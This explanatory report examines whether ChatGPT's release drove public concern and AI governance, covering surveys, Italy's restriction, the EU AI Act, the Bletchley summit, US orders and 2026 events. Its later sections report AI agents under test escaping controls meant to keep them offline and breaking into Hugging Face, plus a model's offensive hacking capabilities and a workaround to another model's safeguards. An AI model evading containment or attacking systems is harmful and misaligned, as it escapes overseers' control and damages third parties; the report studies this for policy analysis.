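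Tian and colleagues also compared posts before and after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. Most posts were neutral in both periods, and posts about education were more often negative than positive. Attitudes became more positive in the seven weeks after GPT-4 appeared, so the more powerful system did not make these users more afraid during that time.

The keyword counts also suggest that a particular worry can fade while general interest continues. Posts that mentioned both ChatGPT and cheating fell from about 15 a day before GPT-4 to fewer than 3 a day after it, while posts that mentioned both ChatGPT and artificial intelligence stayed at around 330 a day. This resembles Downs's account of people tiring of a problem, except that interest in the technology continued. The counts cover only five months, and posts about cheating may have fallen for other reasons, such as the school calendar.

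### Release or warnings?

The timing strongly suggests that ChatGPT's release caused the rise in public attention. The Twitter data end on 26 March 2023, within days of the open letter calling for a six-month pause, so almost all the posts about ChatGPT came before the letter could have influenced them. Newspaper coverage had also been rising for months by then. Press interest in AI was already growing before ChatGPT, but a trend that had taken more than a decade would not produce five times as many headlines in six months. Fast and Horvitz, whose work Brauner and colleagues summarise, found a marked rise in AI coverage in *The New York Times* after 2009, and image generators had attracted coverage in the months before ChatGPT.

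The cause of the rise in concern is much less certain. Pew's December 2022 survey began twelve days after the launch and found 38 percent of Americans mostly concerned, only a point more than a year earlier. So the launch did not frighten people at once, though many had probably not heard of ChatGPT yet. By Pew's next survey, in August 2023, millions of people had used ChatGPT, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and the open letter had appeared. In May, the Center for AI Safety had also published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, signed by hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Any of these events might have worried people, and Pew's surveys cannot separate their effects. AIMS cannot either, because its 2023 wave came after both GPT-4 and the letter.

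To separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of the warnings about AI, researchers would need a group of people exposed to only one of them. No such group existed in the United States, where anyone could use ChatGPT and the news covered the warnings widely. Pauketat and colleagues suggest only that rapid progress in AI and greater coverage of its risks may both have contributed.

The evidence is mixed on whether concern rose because people used ChatGPT or because experts issued warnings. Concern rose at least as much among people who had heard only a little about AI as among those who had heard a lot. If personal experience of ChatGPT had been the main cause, one might expect a larger rise among the better informed. Neri and Cozman, also cited by Brauner and colleagues, argue that public awareness of existential risk may come more from experts' statements than from incidents. But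 the anxiety index began to fall in March 2023 in both regional and national papers, just as the warnings were becoming more prominent. If scientists' alarm had been driving the coverage, the index should have kept rising, although it measures alarm too crudely for this to be strong evidence.

The warnings were also partly a result of the release. Bengio, for example, supported the letter in response to systems he had seen. Journalists who had spent the winter covering ChatGPT were more likely to report what AI researchers feared. ChatGPT could therefore have raised concern indirectly, by prompting experts to speak and giving them an audience. If so, holding it back would have delayed the public's concern even if most people learned about the danger from the news.

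That conclusion is less of a problem for plans to slow AI development than it may seem, for two reasons. First, if experts' warnings persuaded people, disclosure without a general release might have had some of the same effect. Second, ChatGPT's launch is weak evidence about the effect of later launches. ChatGPT was a new kind of product, while later models have mostly been better versions of something familiar. Pew's figures fit this, since concern stayed level after 2023 while companies kept releasing stronger models.

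### An argument without a new system

A small survey in 2026 tested the effect of an argument about AI risk without a new AI release. On 11 March about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

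Before and after the event, people anonymously estimated the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. Kestin and Soares matched the responses of 89 people who had answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, and the mean, calculated from range midpoints, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

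Most people, however, did not change their estimate. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers were the most likely to change theirs. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. For people who had not yet made up their minds, an hour of argument and discussion changed opinions without any new evidence of what AI could do.

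The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed before the talk that the risk should be a global priority, so they were not representative of the general public. Their median estimate was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, although the survey did not ask researchers to assume that companies would be unimpeded. About half the audience is missing from the matched results. Some of those who answered may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is a co-author of the study. The study had no comparison group and did not question participants again weeks later, when the effect might have worn off.

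The event also doesn't show how people would have reacted before ChatGPT. Everyone in the room had lived with capable chatbots for more than three years, and a talk about machines more intelligent than people may be easier to believe after using one that writes well. To find out how much of the persuasion depended on that experience, someone would have needed to give the same talk to a similar audience in 2021.

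## What governments built after ChatGPT, and how much of it lasted

The surge of attention after ChatGPT supports the visibility argument only if it left governments better able to oversee AI. Within a year of the launch, Italy restricted the chatbot; the European Union began rewriting a draft law to cover general-purpose models; Britain held a summit and founded a testing institute; and the United States issued an executive order and founded its own institute.

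The first official reactions concerned ordinary harms. *Rage Against the Intelligent Machines*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in the last week of March 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that chatbots would help criminals write phishing messages, disinformation and malware. That same week, an advocacy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, to suspend OpenAI's GPT products. Governments could act on these complaints first because they already had laws on fraud, privacy and consumer protection.

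### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault at OpenAI exposed some users' data. Ten days later, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI itself cut off access in response to the order, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, though PBS NewsHour's *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023) described this as a block by Italy.

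The Garante could act this quickly because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 2018, already let national authorities restrict the use of personal data while they investigate. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) sets out the conditions for lifting the order. By 30 April OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, name a lawful basis for training on it, let people object or have false statements about them corrected, and ask users their age. It also had to run a public information campaign and introduce proper age verification by the end of September. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that access returned within a month of the order, after OpenAI had let users keep their data out of training.

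The investigation went on much longer. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that in December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) adds that the Garante also faulted the company for lacking age verification and failing to run the campaign. In the regulator's view, OpenAI had still not met two of the conditions from 2023.

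The fine did not last either. The Court of Rome suspended it in March 2025 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026) and annulled it a year later on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the data protection authority of the country where it is established. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, and the Irish authority recognised it in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier infringements, but the court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland (ADVANT Nctm).

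The Garante kept its powers and continued to use them. In January 2025 it imposed a similar restriction on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and in July 2026 it fined Character.AI, an American chatbot company with no office in the EU, as Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* reports.

The Italian case shows that a release can trigger action quickly, since the Garante had nothing to restrict until Italians were using the product. But legislators had created the power it used years earlier and for other reasons. The order also didn't limit how capable OpenAI's next model could be, so the company could meet every condition and keep training.

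### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT's launch. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, banning a few uses and imposing strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. This scheme fitted models with many possible uses badly, which was Rinehart's complaint.

EU member states were discussing drafts of the AI Act that mentioned general-purpose AI from late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT launched. The position they adopted on 6 December 2022 would have applied some of the Act's high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that could be used in high-risk settings, once the Commission had specified how. ChatGPT had launched only six days earlier, too late to influence the text.

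After the launch, legislators began to regulate the models themselves. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for companies that develop them. Under the final law, every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

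Attention also brought opposition to the rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct, partly out of concern for young European developers such as France's Mistral. Negotiators reached a compromise the following month.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Member states adopt their position |
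| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, with duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament and then member states approve the final text |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin to apply |
| 10 July 2025 | Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, two months late |
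| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin to apply to uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin to apply to AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

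The forty-month law in the earlier example was based on the time from proposal to entry into force. But the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 63 months after the proposal, and 44 of those months came after ChatGPT's launch.

The two postponements come from an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They affect the part of the Act that the Commission designed before ChatGPT, while the rules added after the launch kept their dates. The high-risk duties cover many companies and depend on technical standards that were not ready, whereas the rules on the most capable models concern only a few developers. These practical differences could explain the postponements, which makes them weaker evidence for the visibility argument than they first appear.

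The Commission also set up the AI Office in early 2024 to enforce the Act, and planned to give it about 140 staff. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published details of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can ultimately order a provider to withdraw one. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros,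 the maximum is 600 million euros, forty times the Italian fine.

Doubts soon arose about whether these powers covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which had attacked other organisations during tests, because the Act's duties apply when a company places a model on the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October that some legal experts thought the Act did not cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which he said had happened at Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that lawyers disagreed about what the Act covered.

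In November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, but Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said her staff had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. On 4 December ΚΥΠΕ's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that both companies were likely to face EU investigations.

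The Act therefore supports both sides. Legislators already had a draft to amend when ChatGPT came out, and without it they would probably have started years later. ChatGPT made them stricter with companies that develop general-purpose models. But the law they wrote, like the visibility argument, treats release as the decisive moment, so it is least certain to apply to systems the public cannot see.

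### Bletchley and the British institute

In July 2022, the British government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators and had no plans to build anything like an AI testing institute. It kept to that approach in a white paper in March 2023, but soon changed course. In April it announced a taskforce on foundation models with £100 million of initial funding, and in June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

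The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

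This is the strongest of the four cases for the visibility argument, because the government created a new capability within a year of ChatGPT and had prepared little beforehand. But it does not show that people had to use the system before officials would act. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May 2023, and announced the summit a week after researchers and executives published their statement on extinction. As with public opinion, the release and the warnings came too close together to separate their effects.

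The institute continued after the government that founded it left office. By 2025 its budget was about £66 million a year. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, told it to concentrate on crime and national security, and dropped bias and free speech from its work. It kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, and it measured the 4.2-month doubling time cited earlier.

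It has never gained legal power, however, so it cannot demand a model or block a release and relies on developers to cooperate. The Labour Party won the 2024 election having promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) lists no such bill. Britain gained technical knowledge and staff from the surge of attention but postponed the question of legal powers.

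### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make companies report when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. This threshold was ten times the EU law's, and probably no model had reached it yet. The order also gave federal agencies dozens of tasks.

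Here too, officials had done some of the work before ChatGPT. In October 2022 the White House published a set of principles called the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology was finishing a framework for managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023. Also in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China because of what computing power might do for the Chinese military.

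The order was easy to undo because it was not a statute. Congress held many hearings and private forums on AI but passed no general law. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

The testing institute that accompanied the order lasted longer. The administration had placed it within the standards agency, and Congress gave it up to $10 million in its first year. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave it a greater role in competition and national security. So the government still had a testing office when the White House turned to vetting frontier models in 2026.

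Much of the federal government's attention to AI did not become detailed policy. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. The researchers used an AI model to rate how fully each document covered 24 kinds of risk. A document earned the top rating for a risk if it described specific measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it earned the top rating. The documents rarely discussed dangers from several AI agents interacting, which became an urgent problem within months. Hung and colleagues caution that other laws may cover some of these risks.

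### DeepSeek-R1 and the Paris summit

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best publicly available model of this kind, and anyone could download it or use it free in an app. Within a week the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors thought AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed.

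American officials reacted immediately, focusing mostly on China. Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Members of Congress proposed banning the DeepSeek app from government devices and cutting ties with Chinese AI research. Several countries restricted the app over privacy or security. These measures concerned who ran the service and where users' data went. They did not address the risk that systems like R1 might become too capable to control, even though anyone could download R1 and remove its safeguards.

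The Paris AI Action Summit opened three weeks after the release. French organisers had already widened the agenda from safety to investment and public benefit. President Macron announced 109 billion euros of planned private investment in France, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen a plan to mobilise 200 billion for AI across Europe. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. That week the Commission also said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for AI harms, and Britain renamed its institute.

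R1 did not cause all of this. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out, as his party had promised the previous summer, and the French agenda also predated R1. But the episode shows that a widely used, capable system can push governments towards speeding up. ChatGPT came from an American company when Washington felt comfortably ahead, and R1 came from a Chinese company that seemed to have almost caught up. The visibility argument correctly predicts that governments will respond to what they see, but it does little to explain why their response depended on who built the system.

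### California and New York

Two American states passed their main laws on frontier AI well after the first surge of attention. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models used only inside the company, so the law depends less on release than the EU's does. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

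New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025. The governor signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

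SB 53 became law 34 months after ChatGPT's launch, when Pew's measure of public concern had been level for two years. Its history fits Kingdon's account of how proposals become acceptable. The governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked experts for advice. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, then based SB 53 largely on their report. This is encouraging for people who want to slow AI development, because legislators kept improving a proposal after the excitement had passed. But new models kept appearing, and the experts cited advances since the veto as a reason to act. California therefore does not show what legislators would have done if AI had stopped advancing.

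Other states also did a good deal of preparation. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. The reports gave more space to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they usually discussed only briefly. The number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 in 2024. Congress rejected a Trump administration proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, so states remained free to keep regulating AI.

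### Soares on COVID-19

Eight weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Nate Soares predicted in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) that even an alarming event would do little to improve how governments handle AI. In early 2021 he had advised people worried about large-scale risks to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. If the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, after COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, he did not expect it to agree on restraining AI.

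Soares meant the comparison with gain-of-function research to favour the optimists. He thought that only a few researchers really wanted that work, while enormous economic interests want AI, and that the case for expecting disaster from AI is more abstract. Yet he judged that campaigners against gain-of-function research had achieved "approximately nothing". He argued that anyone who still expected governments to behave well after a warning shot had to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

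Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, gave the best reply. He argued that governments are large and inconsistent, so they can fail at one problem and succeed at a harder one, and that COVID-19 is a single example. Another commenter suggested that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had probably been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, since states have much stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, a critic added the responses to the 9/11 attacks and the millennium bug as examples. He thought a response was more likely when an event harms people suddenly and may affect decision-makers personally, and when workable options already exist.

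A defender of Soares answered that AI demands more than governments have achieved on any of these problems. A commenter on So8res's post recalled research by Anders Sandberg, who found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had limited military value, and companies could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but AI is valuable and hard to replace.

In another reply, a commenter called LawrenceC predicted what happened after 2022 rather well, arguing that governments have a lot of inertia and find it easiest to do things for which they already have a template. Italy used its data protection law, the EU amended a draft law, and Biden used a statute from the Korean War. Of the four responses, only the British institute was substantially new, and it needed no legislation.

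ChatGPT's launch is an imperfect test of Soares's prediction because it did not plainly reveal a larger danger, as a warning shot in the strict sense would. Nothing that followed proves him wrong by his own standard, an international agreement to stop dangerous research, but governments did build more regulatory capacity than "approximately nothing". COVID-19 also looks like a slightly less discouraging precedent now that the US government has restricted funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, although it did so only in May 2025.

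A later essay, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, uses ChatGPT to explain why people react differently to the same event. When its author saw ChatGPT, she immediately concluded that human-level AI would arrive in her lifetime. She attributes this mostly to the years she had already spent working out what such a system would mean. People without that preparation saw a clever program. Governments' reactions also seem to depend on earlier preparation, which is a reason to do the work before a striking event rather than wait for one.

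Even a prepared response may not be enough. In a quick forecast under Soares's post, Eli Lifland put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75 percent, the chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready at 50 percent, and the chance that they would have enough influence to carry it out at 35 percent. He gave the plan only a 5 percent chance of turning a disaster into a good outcome, which makes the combined probability about 0.7 percent. He doubted that anything would work much more than he doubted that governments would listen.

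### Which side the four responses support

| Response | Ready before ChatGPT | Time after launch | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's restriction | Data protection law and a regulator | 4 months | Lifted in 2023; later fine annulled |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Draft law with a provision on general-purpose AI | 20 months to become law, 44 to become enforceable | In force; first requests sent |
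| British institute | Very little | 11 months | Renamed; tests models but has no legal powers |
| US order and institute | Old statute and new guidelines | 11 months | Order revoked; institute renamed |

Britain's institute best supports the view that governments respond to systems they can see. Italy's restriction supports it too, but only for regulators using powers they already have. The EU's rules better support the case for giving policy time, because they are the strongest and most durable of the four and took the longest, even with a nineteen-month head start.

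Biden's order complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that a visible AI system can prompt quick action, but the order was too weak to survive a change of president. With more time, Congress might have passed a statute. Slower AI development would not have changed the election date, though, and the order would have been just as easy to revoke. A slowdown gives officials more time to develop policy, but more elections also take place during that time, so it helps measures still in preparation more than measures that depend on one president.

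OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, three weeks before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. If agents with those abilities had arrived a month later, the powers would already have been in place. That would have made less difference than the dates suggest, because the AI Office took another four weeks to send its first questions and did not ask about the incidents until the autumn.

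## Attention without a general release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic described a model so good at hacking that the company would not put it on general sale. In July, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. Governments reacted to both within days, although the public could use neither system. This conflicts with the view that officials become aware of what AI can do only when developers deploy it.

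### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Many of the partners had already been doing so for several weeks. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available and had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials.

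In those few weeks, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic's claims about its own product deserve suspicion, but software flaws are easy to check, and the developers had already fixed the examples it described. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The European Commission had confirmed a day earlier that it would get access too, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order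 reviving the safety review he abolished*.

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

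Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. By May, a newer version had completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

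Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. As Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts, they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Similar benchmark scores do not prove similar abilities. But if the sceptics were right, officials paid more attention to Mythos Preview, which they could not buy, than to an equally capable model on general sale, possibly because Anthropic's refusal to sell Mythos alarmed them.

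### From a bank meeting to an export ban

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street's banks to a meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to defend their systems. Many of the executives were already in Washington, which made a quick meeting easier. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television.

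Companies with early access then warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how an administration that had opposed AI regulation began to consider it. Hassett suggested that developers should have to prove models safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed most such worries but conceded that these cyber risks were "more on the real side".

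The administration's first formal step was much milder than Hassett's idea. Trump postponed an executive order in May because he feared it would stifle innovation, Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other organisations received it. Some industry officials had asked for 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

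The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the National Security Agency to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government early access. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing. It did require federal agencies to strengthen their defences, hire more security specialists and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

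Under Trump's order, the government's access begins before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so it covers models like Mythos Preview that never go on general sale. The EU's AI Act applies when a model reaches the market. Trump signed his order eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, while President Biden signed his eleven months after the launch of ChatGPT. But Biden's order required companies to report their test results, and Trump's only invited them to cooperate. Amodei welcomed Trump's order as an incremental step and asked for more.

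On 12 June the administration acted far more forcefully when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two models it had just released, Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, written by lawyers and published by Mondaq, called this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

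This episode lends some support to the visibility argument, because the ban followed a general release. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and such workarounds are hard to predict before a product has users. But officials already feared what such a model could do because of what they had heard about Mythos Preview. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that officials also held back OpenAI's latest model that month before the public had it. So even in June, the government did not need a general release in order to act.

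Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but said the process should be based on technical facts and that this one was not. The government relented after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

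The ban also made European politicians worry about depending on technology that Washington could switch off, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. As with DeepSeek's R1, governments noticed a powerful model and then worried about which country controlled it.

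The ban may also make developers less willing to share what they know. Amodei had published an essay on the dangers of his company's models two days before the order arrived, and critics told him he had brought the order on himself. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to learn and developers escape regulation by concealing the rest. A company that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell the White House. Disclosure can't replace release as a source of evidence if it depends on companies volunteering information that may lose them their market.

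### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 several OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a security test. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that was used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), citing METR's investigation, reported that about 700 agents took part. People had earlier believed that one or two agents were involved.

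People outside OpenAI learned of this danger because the agents damaged another company, and even then the facts came out slowly. Nobody outside OpenAI could have learned of it by using the company's products.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents; staff let the test continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
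| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish detailed reports |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the date of Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI did not at first know that it was responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

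The public therefore waited 24 days after the first alert to hear from OpenAI, and 60 days to learn how many agents had been involved. OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the June alert, which OpenAI disclosed in its own report.

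An incident can alert officials only if somebody reports it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, no outside victim would have announced it, and the company might have said much less. Few countries have a reliable way to learn of such incidents. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

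### Congress gets a better argument

Two days after OpenAI's admission, members of the House introduced two bills on frontier AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their advanced systems. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the government license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

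Work on the FRONTIER Act began before Hugging Face, though the timing makes it look like a response. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a 269-page draft on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would require the largest frontier developers to hire independent auditors every six months and would fine them up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also give the federal testing office $300 million over three years, making its annual funding about ten times what it received in its first year.

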